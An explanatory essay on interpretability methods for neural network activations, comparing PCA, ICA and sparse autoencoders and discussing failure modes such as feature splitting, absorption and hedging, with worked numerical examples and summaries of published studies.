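# Interpretability of sparse and variance-concentrating bases for neural network activations

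## Activations, bases and two ways of concentrating energy

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, that the next layer takes as its input. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation vector for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Training adjusted the network until its predictions were good, without anyone deciding what each number should represent.

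Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network's activations represent. One common technique is to rewrite the activation vectors in a coordinate system where a few coordinates carry most of the energy, then check whether people can interpret those coordinates. Energy can be concentrated in a few coordinates in two different ways, and the arguments in this field are easier to follow when the two are distinguished.

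### Rewriting a vector

Call the activation vector $h$ and its length $d$. A basis is a set of $d$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ such that every vector has exactly one set of coefficients $c_i$ with

$$h = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_d v_d .$$

One direction together with its coefficient on each input makes up a component. If the directions all have length one and stand at right angles to each other (an orthonormal basis), each coefficient is just the dot product $c_i = v_i \cdot h$, and the sum of squares stays the same:

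$$\|h\|^2 = \sum_i h_i^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 .$$

Signal engineers call this sum of squares the energy. Flierl's *Transform Coding* describes every orthonormal transform as a rotation of the coordinate system. For example, $h = (3, 1)$ has energy 10. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coefficients become about 2.83 and −1.41, with energies 8 and 2. The total is still 10, but the larger coordinate's share has fallen from 90% to 80%. A rotation can either spread energy out or concentrate it, so the choice of basis matters.

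Whether a network's original coordinates have special standing depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a simple argument that they have none in word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words at its input. If we apply any invertible linear map $M$ to the embeddings and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that multiply them, the model behaves identically but the coordinates change, so there was no reason to expect the original ones to mean anything individually. The residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, is similar. The feed-forward blocks inside the layers do single out their coordinates, because they apply a nonlinear function to each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for its directions.

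### Why neurons respond to several things

A privileged basis gives neurons a chance of aligning with concepts, meaning properties of inputs that a person can state in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, to include reusable units of information that no human vocabulary covers. In language models, neurons often don't align with concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and no short description of it will be much use.

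The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very small model. Their inputs $x$ were synthetic, with $n$ variables standing in for concepts. Each variable was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The model had to squeeze $x$ into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover it:

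$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss was the squared error, with more weight on some variables than on others. With five variables and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the variables were active. When they were active all the time, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When they were rarely active, the model stored extra variables along directions that overlapped. The ReLU turned out to be essential. In a version with twenty variables and five dimensions, a purely linear model kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

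The scheme works as long as variables are rarely active together. Suppose five variables are assigned unit directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only variable 1 is active, with value 1, the reading for each of its two neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the reading for each of the other two is −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a slightly negative bias $b$ removes the 0.31s, so only variable 1 has a nonzero output. If variables 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the reading for variable 2, which is absent, is 0.62, while the readings for the two that are present are only 0.19 each.

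It's a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, since earlier work found that they can arise even when there are no more concepts than neurons. They also caution that methods for finding overlapping directions can find interpretable ones even where there is no superposition, so such directions don't prove it either.

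### Energy compaction, and what it was for

The idea of concentrating energy in a few coordinates came from image compression, long before it was applied to neural network activations. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Suppose two neighbours each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each pixel accounts for half of the total variance. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives new ones proportional to the sum and difference of the two pixels. Their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, so the sum carries 95% of the total. An encoder can then store the sum precisely and the difference coarsely, or discard the difference.

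The general version is the Karhunen-Loève transform, which is the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA). Let $\mu$ be the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top]$. The variance of the data along a unit direction $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. If $\Sigma$ has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, then

$$u^\top \Sigma u = \sum_i \lambda_i \, (u \cdot v_i)^2 .$$

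The squared terms on the right add up to one, so the variance along $u$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is at most $\lambda_1$ and reaches that value when $u = v_1$, so $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variance. Repeating the argument among the directions orthogonal to those already found gives $v_2$, $v_3$ and so on. Concentrating variance in the first few components is called energy compaction, and for every $k$, no orthonormal basis puts more variance into its first $k$ components than the PCA basis does.

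In *How I Came Up with the Discrete Cosine Transform*, Ahmed (1991) recalls being intrigued in the early 1970s that the Karhunen-Loève transform was optimal but had no efficient algorithm. He looked for a fast approximation built from cosine waves, since these closely resembled the optimal directions for typical image data. The US National Science Foundation declined to fund the work, and one reviewer found the idea "too simple". The discrete cosine transform appeared in 1974 and later became the core of the JPEG image format. It uses the same cosines for every picture. They don't correspond to objects in the scene, which nobody needed at the time; a sharp edge, for example, has energy in a great many of them.

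The same engineering is now applied to the activations of language models. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) compress the key-value cache, the vectors a transformer saves for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. They run PCA once on calibration data and use the same basis for every request. An algorithm then divides a fixed budget of bits among the components, giving more to those with high variance and none to many of those with the lowest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.8 with the full cache and 56.9 with a cache about a twentieth of the size. *SPECTRA* (2026) also relies on the fact that most of the energy of keys and values lies in a small subspace. Activations are therefore compressible in this sense, but no step of the procedure requires knowing what a component means.

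Even for compression, variance is only a proxy for importance. Staniszewski and Łańcucki leave the first four tokens of the context uncompressed. PCA reconstructs the initial tokens worse than later ones, and the model attends to them disproportionately, so compressing them at high ratios could severely reduce accuracy. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) uses a closely related transform but allocates bits according to how much errors affect the output rather than how large they are in the cache.

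### The same few directions, or a different few each time

PCA concentrates variance in one short list of directions that serves for every input. The usual summary is the share of variance that the first $k$ components carry, and from it the number of components needed for 90%:

$$\mathrm{EV}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}, \qquad n_{90} = \text{the smallest } k \text{ with } \mathrm{EV}(k) \ge 0.9 .$$

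Explained variance also makes sense for any other method that produces a reconstruction $\hat h$ of each activation vector. One computes the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and subtracts it from one:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\sum \|h - \mu\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU},$$

with both sums running over the inputs.

A small example has four activation vectors, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is zero and their total energy is 40. The principal components are the two axes, with variances 9 and 1. If we keep only the horizontal axis, the squared errors add up to 4, so FVU is 0.1, explained variance is 90%, and $n_{90}$ is 1. The horizontal axis holds 90% of the energy of every vector, but the full description isn't sparse, because both coefficients are always nonzero.

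Sparse coding aims at something else. It looks for a dictionary, a set of directions usually more numerous than the dimensions, such that each input needs only a few of them. Which few may change completely from one input to the next. Writing the dictionary as the columns of a matrix $D$, the problem is to find $D$ and coefficients $z$ with

$$h \approx D z \quad \text{and} \quad \|z\|_0 \text{ small},$$

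where $\|z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $z$. The average of that count over the inputs is L0.

Suppose we have eight activation vectors in four dimensions, each of length 3 and pointing in the positive or negative direction along one axis: (3, 0, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and so on. PCA cannot concentrate their variance in fewer components, because the variance is the same in every direction. Each component explains 25%, so three explain 75% and $n_{90}$ is 4, the maximum. PCA also cannot identify the axes, because the eigenvalues are equal and every rotation of the basis is equally good. A dictionary of eight directions, one for each vector, reconstructs every vector perfectly from a single active component, so FVU is 0 and L0 is 1.

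Both data sets are compact, but each measure captures the compactness of only one of them. $n_{90}$ depends only on the data, while L0 also depends on the dictionary used. L0 means little without the FVU, since any dictionary can reach a low L0 if poor reconstruction is allowed.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the contrast using autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild their own input from an internal code. An ordinary compressing autoencoder has a code much shorter than the input and works much like PCA. A sparse autoencoder can have a code longer than the input, provided that only a few entries are nonzero at a time. This design is motivated by the fact that all the text on the internet involves an enormous number of concepts, while a single sentence involves very few. If that is also true of what a network stores, its activations should look more like the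 eight vectors than the four. Compression results such as the one for the key-value cache don't test this assumption.

### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding has its own history outside AI. As Barez and colleagues recount, neuroscientists in the 1990s decomposed natural images this way and found components surprisingly similar to the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. The older algorithms search for a fresh $z$ for every input, which is too slow for the quantities of data a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single encoding step:

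$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\, P(z).$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Each entry of $z$ is the activity of one latent, $\sigma$ determines which latents are on, $P$ is a penalty on activity, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dictionaries are large; the SAEs in the Llama Scope collection for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, which is 8 or 32 times the dimension of the activation vectors.

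The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $P$:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative entries to zero and charges for the sum of the rest, which discourages activity but also shrinks the latents that ought to be on.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
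- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it and leaves whatever exceeds it unchanged.

Suppose the encoder's values before $\sigma$ are (5, 0.4, −1, 3) for one input and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for another. ReLU leaves three latents on for the first input and all four for the second. TopK with $k = 2$ leaves two on for each. BatchTopK with the same $k$ keeps the four largest values across both inputs, which are 5, 3, 0.9 and 0.4, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps 5 and 3 for the first input and 0.9 for the second.

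The L1 penalty is used in place of a count of active entries because a tiny adjustment of $z$ does not change the count, so the count provides no useful gradient for training. JumpReLU does penalise the count, using an approximate gradient. With L1, the network could lower the penalty without switching anything off by making $z$ smaller and the dictionary directions longer, so designers usually fix the length of those directions at one. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU, and TopK SAEs commonly run with $k$ between 32 and 150.

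The loss is lower when reconstruction is more accurate and uses fewer latents. None of these formulas measures whether the latents correspond to concepts, so people have to check that afterwards.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In the weakest sense, a component is interpretable if a person can describe it. People usually do this by collecting the texts on which the component is most active and looking for what they share. Shu and colleagues also cover a second method, which is to list the output words whose vectors align best with the component's direction. The two descriptions can differ because the first is about what activates the component, while the second is about what it makes the model more likely to write.

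A stronger sense is that the description predicts the component's activity. Peng and colleagues explain the basic test. A language model marks which texts in a set contain the described concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks match the component's actual values. This gives an automated interpretability score. A description can look right and still fail this test, and looking only at the strongest examples would not reveal the failure. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because another latent, specific to that word, includes part of its direction.

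The third sense is causal, meaning that changing the component has the effect we would expect from its description. If a component stands for blue, turning it up should move the output towards blue things. Prediction doesn't guarantee this. Shu and colleagues describe work on formal languages in which latents tracked parts of speech or syntactic depth, but intervening on them frequently left the model's predictions unchanged. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the component is the only one involved. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that turns a model's refusals up or down, but other structures that matter for refusing may still exist elsewhere in the network.

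People who disagree about whether a basis is interpretable often mean different things by "interpretable", which explains some of the disagreement but not all of it.

### Four positions

Many researchers who work with SAEs think that sparse dictionaries find the network's own concepts, so a good latent reveals how the network represents something. Others think the components worth studying are the ones that give the shortest accurate description of the activations, whether or not they are sparse. Sceptics reply that interpretable components can come from the structure of the data and the way researchers score descriptions, so they may be poor evidence of what the network has learned. A fourth view is that single directions are the wrong unit of analysis, because concepts fill subspaces of several dimensions, or curves within them, and a method that looks for single directions will split them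 into pieces.

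## The case that sparse dictionaries find the network's own concepts

The case for sparse dictionaries begins with a hypothesis about how networks store concepts. Elhage and colleagues argue that because networks consist mostly of linear operations, directions are a natural format for concepts. An activation vector would then be a sum, with one direction for each concept present in the input, scaled by how strongly it is present. Under superposition these directions overlap, which is tolerable while few concepts are present at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reason backwards from this. If superposition only pays when concepts are rare, a network that uses it must have rare concepts, so it may be possible to recover them by looking for directions that rebuild each activation vector from a few active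 components. They assume that

$$h = \sum_j a_j g_j \quad \text{with most } a_j = 0,$$

where the $g_j$ are the unknown directions the network uses, and they hope that every $g_j$ has a close match in the learned dictionary.

The claim that sparse dictionaries find the network's own concepts is stronger than the claim that sparse components are easy to read. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is in some sense a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every concept has its own neuron. If so, a good dictionary would list the neurons of that larger network. This inference assumes that concepts are directions, that each concept occurs rarely, and that sparse coding recovers the directions that generated the data rather than another set that also represents the data sparsely. Theorems give conditions under which sparse coding recovers the right directions,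 but it is a separate question whether a language model's activations meet those conditions.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran the best-known of the 1990s experiments on natural images in 1996. Their dictionary rebuilt small patches of photographs from a few entries each, and the entries looked like short edges, each at a particular place and angle. PCA on such patches gives wave patterns that span the whole patch. The algorithm had no built-in information about edges, so the result suggested that sparsity could find structure that variance misses.

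### Three vectors in a plane

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network stores three concepts in it, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \quad g_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad g_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Each input contains exactly one of the concepts, and all three are equally likely. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

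$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top + g_3 g_3^\top\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes, and any single component leaves 50% of the variance unexplained. Two components reconstruct the activations exactly but don't match the concepts. If we choose the horizontal and vertical axes, the vertical coefficient is 0.87 for $g_2$, −0.87 for $g_3$ and 0 for $g_1$, so that component contrasts two concepts.

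Suppose a dictionary has three entries and allows one active entry per input, with a positive coefficient. It can rebuild a vector exactly only if the active entry points in the same direction as the vector. The three entries must therefore be $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, apart from their order and lengths. L0 is 1, explained variance is 100%, and each entry identifies one concept. An SAE can compute these activations in its single encoding step. When concept 1 is present, the dot products with the three entries are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

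The example is favourable because each input contains only one concept. Suppose instead that every input contains exactly two of the three. Since $g_1 + g_2 = -g_3$, and likewise for the other pairs, the activation vectors are now $-g_1$, $-g_2$ and $-g_3$. A dictionary made of these three vectors again reconstructs every activation with an L0 of 1, but its entries represent "everything except concept 1" and so on. The dictionary of actual concepts needs an L0 of 2. The wrong dictionary therefore scores better on the usual measures, so the argument depends on the assumption that concepts are rare.

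### The founding studies

Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on the residual streams of two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using an automated interpretability score. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which a component was highly active and wrote a description of the component. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the component's activity, token by token, on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

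Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components from each of five sources: an SAE, the layer's original coordinates, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components by making their distributions as unlike a bell curve as possible. SAE latents scored far higher than the rest in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. They suggest that the scoring might partly explain this, since components in late layers are often best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring model was not given.

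The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and GPT-4 had described the lowest-scoring one as "actions performed by a subject or object". The ICA baseline was also weaker than it could have been. One of the paper's researchers explained in the discussion under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post that announced the paper, that ICA had seen 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders because no fast enough implementation was available. The researcher doubted that more data would help much, since ICA can't learn more components than there are dimensions and so can't represent rare concepts.

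Another of the paper's results is in slight tension with that reply. Dictionaries with fewer entries than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, though the larger ones accounted for more of the activations. The advantage over PCA therefore can't come only from having room for extra directions. Some of it may come from looking for directions with occasional large values. Across all the dictionaries, latents with more heavy-tailed or skewed activity scored slightly higher (correlations of about 0.2), while a latent's score was almost uncorrelated with its variance (0.02). ICA looks for similar directions, which would explain why it was the best of the alternatives.

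The causal experiment in the same paper is in some ways better evidence. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers ran it on the same sentence with a different name in place of Bob, saved the components' values, and copied them one by one into the run on the original sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, copying SAE latents brought the model's predictions close to those for the other name in fewer steps, and with smaller changes to the activations, than copying principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the test covered only one task, and the dictionaries lost information. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts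 text, from 25 to 40.

Scores from language models might reflect what language models find easy to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a human judge instead in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and an annotator rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, not only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is very large, but the only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

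It was initially unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to more abstract things, such as errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, which is hard to explain as a reaction to particular words.

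About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million live latents, compared with about 2.7 million in the middle-sized dictionary. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of concepts is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations. They used the training loss as a proxy for quality because low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable latents, so the experiment couldn't show that this was the right loss to use.

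### Comparisons since 2025

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models, studying how Google's Gemma 2 models recall facts such as the official language of a region. It decomposed the activations of the feed-forward blocks with SAEs, PCA, ICA and random directions, and scored the components much as Cunningham and colleagues had. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the SAE latents scored about 0.64, roughly twice as high as ICA, the best alternative. In a separate comparison, latents from the residual stream scored about 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons.

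The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Each score is a correlation over six text samples, three of them chosen because the component was highly active on them. The paper's appendix lists ICA with four times as many components as dimensions, which ordinary ICA can't produce. It also gives SAE training settings that don't match the ready-made SAEs described in the main text. Chen and colleagues also found that switching off strongly active latents reduced the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as switching off neurons. But they switched off each latent by replacing the whole activation vector with a reconstruction, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction error.

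Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoided written descriptions altogether. They took texts with known labels and asked how well a single unit's activity separates the labels. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activity on texts with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ stand for entropy in bits. The unit's separability is

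$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

which is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The table gives the average over units in Gemma 2 2B for two of the five data sets, the 14 categories of DBpedia and the 4 news topics of AG News.

| Units | L0 | DBpedia | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | – | 0.405 | 0.366 |
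| SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.543 | 0.567 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.621 | 0.650 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.644 | 0.626 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.680 | 0.709 |

The sparser SAE did better at both sizes, as the sparsity argument predicts. But the measure favours sparse units by construction. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activity falls under one label, so a latent active on a single text would get a perfect score whatever the text was about. They also didn't include a PCA or ICA baseline, so their results don't show whether the benefit is specific to sparse coding or would also come from other changes of basis.

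Their attempts to erase a concept, so that the model fails on one label but not the others, give mixed support. Dampening each unit only at activity levels typical of the target label was more selective with SAE latents than with the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the most relevant units to zero was more selective with SAE latents in only 19 of 40. For parts of speech, zeroing latents in the sparser 65,000-latent SAE cut accuracy by 68 percentage points on both the target label and the others, which shouldn't happen if each latent stood for a single part of speech.

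I think these studies show fairly convincingly that sparse latents are easier to describe than neurons, and usually easier than principal components. It is harder to establish that the latents are the network's own concepts. Neither of the recent studies included an untrained network as a control, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar SAE quality metrics for randomly initialized and trained transformers.

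### Splitting and absorption

Another objection to the sparsity argument is that the sparsest dictionary may not be the true one, even when concepts are directions and are rare. The mildest version of this problem is feature splitting. Suppose a text about algebra produces the activation vector $m + a$ and a text about geometry produces $m + g$, where $m$ is the direction for mathematics and all three directions are orthogonal with length one. A dictionary containing $m$, $a$ and $g$ needs two active latents for each text. A dictionary containing only the combinations $m + a$ and $m + g$ needs one, and it reconstructs both texts just as well. If the dictionary vectors are scaled to length one, the L1 penalty is also lower for the combinations, at 1.41 per text instead of 2. But the dictionary of combinations has no latent for mathematics in general.

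In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one latent for Gemma 2 2B was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't think this is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail could be useful. But it means that the number of latents is not a count of the network's concepts. One proposed solution is to compare dictionaries by the length of the code they require instead of by L0.

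Absorption is more serious, because it produces latents whose descriptions look right but are wrong. It occurs when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it using an SAE with four latents and four concepts represented by orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Concept 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. But when concept 1 could occur only with concept 0, latent 0 stopped responding whenever concept 1 was present, and the direction of latent 1 became the sum of the two concepts' directions.

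With one latent per concept, latents 0 and 1 together are active an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 times per input. With absorption, the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, because a single latent covers the inputs that contain both concepts. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so any penalty on activity favours absorption.

Chanin and colleagues also examined the earlier example of a latent for words starting with S that misses "short", which comes from one of the public Gemma SAEs. The latent had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it catches). A separate latent specific to "short" pointed only slightly towards the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent usually did. Removing the "short" latent made the model much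 worse at spelling the word's first letter, but removing it no longer had much effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction. The dictionary therefore still contained the first-letter information, but in the latent for "short", where someone reading the descriptions would not have looked for it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the latent's description doesn't reveal which cases it will miss.

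### Hedging and the wrong L0

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how the reconstruction term, like sparsity pressure, can cause errors. This happens when the dictionary is too small. Suppose concepts A and B have orthogonal directions, half of the inputs containing A also contain B, and B never occurs alone. The activation vectors are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. If the SAE has only one latent for both concepts, pointing it at A leaves a squared error of 1 over the two vectors, while pointing it at (0.85, 0.53), about 32 degrees towards B, leaves only 0.38. The lower-error latent mixes the two concepts, and its direction is the one that PCA without centring would choose. Real dictionaries probably always leave some concepts out, and concepts in text are often correlated, so this could happen often.

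A larger dictionary reduces hedging but allows more splitting and absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that even a large enough dictionary can go wrong if the number of active latents, L0, is wrong. Suppose A and B now occur alone or together, so that the activation vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), equally often. The dictionary has one latent for each concept, but a TopK rule allows only one to be active. The correct dictionary misses half of the third vector, which leaves an error of 1 out of a total energy of 4, or 25%. If the first latent tilts towards B by the same 32 degrees as before, it can approximate both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the error falls to under 10%. If two latents can be active, the correct dictionary has no error. So when L0 is too low, choosing the dictionary with the higher explained variance means choosing the wrong one.

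Too high an L0 is also a problem. In the example with three vectors at 120 degrees, if two entries may be active instead of one, any three directions spread around the circle can rebuild every vector in the plane, so nothing singles out the original three.

Nobody knows the right L0 for real activations in advance. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between L0 and explained variance, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition. In the first-letter experiments, latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while latents in high-L0 SAEs tended to catch more cases but were wrong more often. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues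 warn against treating those values as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter. Still, they make it hard to read the separability results as a reason to keep lowering L0.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can reply that these faults come from a particular training objective, and that a better one might correct them. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It divides the latents into nested groups, such as the first thousand and the first four thousand, and each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. The training loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

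In the four-concept example, suppose the smallest group contains only latent 0. If latent 0 stays active on inputs with both concepts, the group misses only concept 1 and has a squared error of 1 on those inputs. If latent 0 is inactive there, as it is under absorption, the group misses both concepts and the error is 2. The group doesn't contain a more specific latent that could fill the gap, so training now penalizes absorption. Bussmann and colleagues reported that SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B had less absorption than ordinary SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction.

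However, this fix makes hedging more likely, because the small group is itself a dictionary with too few entries. In the same example, the small group's error is lowest when latent 0 tilts about 13 degrees towards concept 1. A larger first group would have room for both concepts, so latent 0 would not have to tilt, but one of the group's latents could then absorb the other.

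## The case for compactness itself: principal components and description length

L0 is easy to measure, and researchers use it as a proxy for interpretability, but splitting and absorption show that it is an imperfect one. An alternative is to judge a basis by how compactly it describes the activations, whether or not each input uses only a few components. One version of this approach uses principal components, and another counts the bits needed to encode the activations.

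### Principal components against neurons

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, argue for principal components by comparing them with neurons. They posted a first version in 2020 and mainly study AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They want an explanation to be complete, meaning that it reflects what the layer does, and also understandable. The layer's equation would be complete but unreadable. They argue that explaining a handful of neurons sacrifices some completeness and some understandability.

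Researchers collected activation vectors for a large set of photographs, ran PCA on each layer, and displayed images corresponding to successive points along each component and each neuron's axis. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share with individual neurons took 2,782 of the layer's 4,096. In most layers, deleting the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than deleting the highest-variance neurons.

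PCA had to do at least as well as the neuron axes in the first comparison, because no orthonormal basis, including the neuron axes, captures more variance with the same number of components. The size of the gap still shows how strongly the neurons' activities are correlated. The deletion result is harder to interpret because 42 components carry far more variance than 42 neurons, so deleting the components removes more of the activation.

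The user study doesn't have this problem. Twenty-two participants saw two versions of each visualization, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. But the task only tests whether people can see a gradual change along an axis. They could pass without being able to name what was changing, or when several things were changing at once. The study also compared principal components only with neurons. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments on language models, SAE latents mostly scored higher than either.

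### Right angles and ties

One objection to PCA is that its components have to be orthogonal, while a network's concepts may not be. Suppose a layer stores two concepts along unit directions $a$ and $b$, 60 degrees apart, and their strengths vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix is $\Sigma = aa^\top + bb^\top$, and

$$\Sigma(a+b) = (1 + \cos 60°)(a+b), \qquad \Sigma(a-b) = (1 - \cos 60°)(a-b).$$

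The principal components are therefore the sum and the difference of the two directions, with 75% and 25% of the variance. PC1 roughly measures how much of both concepts is present, and PC2 measures which is stronger. Neither component matches a concept, and more data wouldn't change that.

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an early version of the AlexNet project, tested whether PCA and ICA could recover the frequency, angle and phase of 28 artificial edge detectors from their activations. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle. ICA found all three, which the researchers suggest may be because it doesn't require orthogonal components. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a trained image classifier, ICA found all seven properties the researchers expected, while PCA missed two. The researchers judged the matches by eye, knowing what they were looking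 for, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

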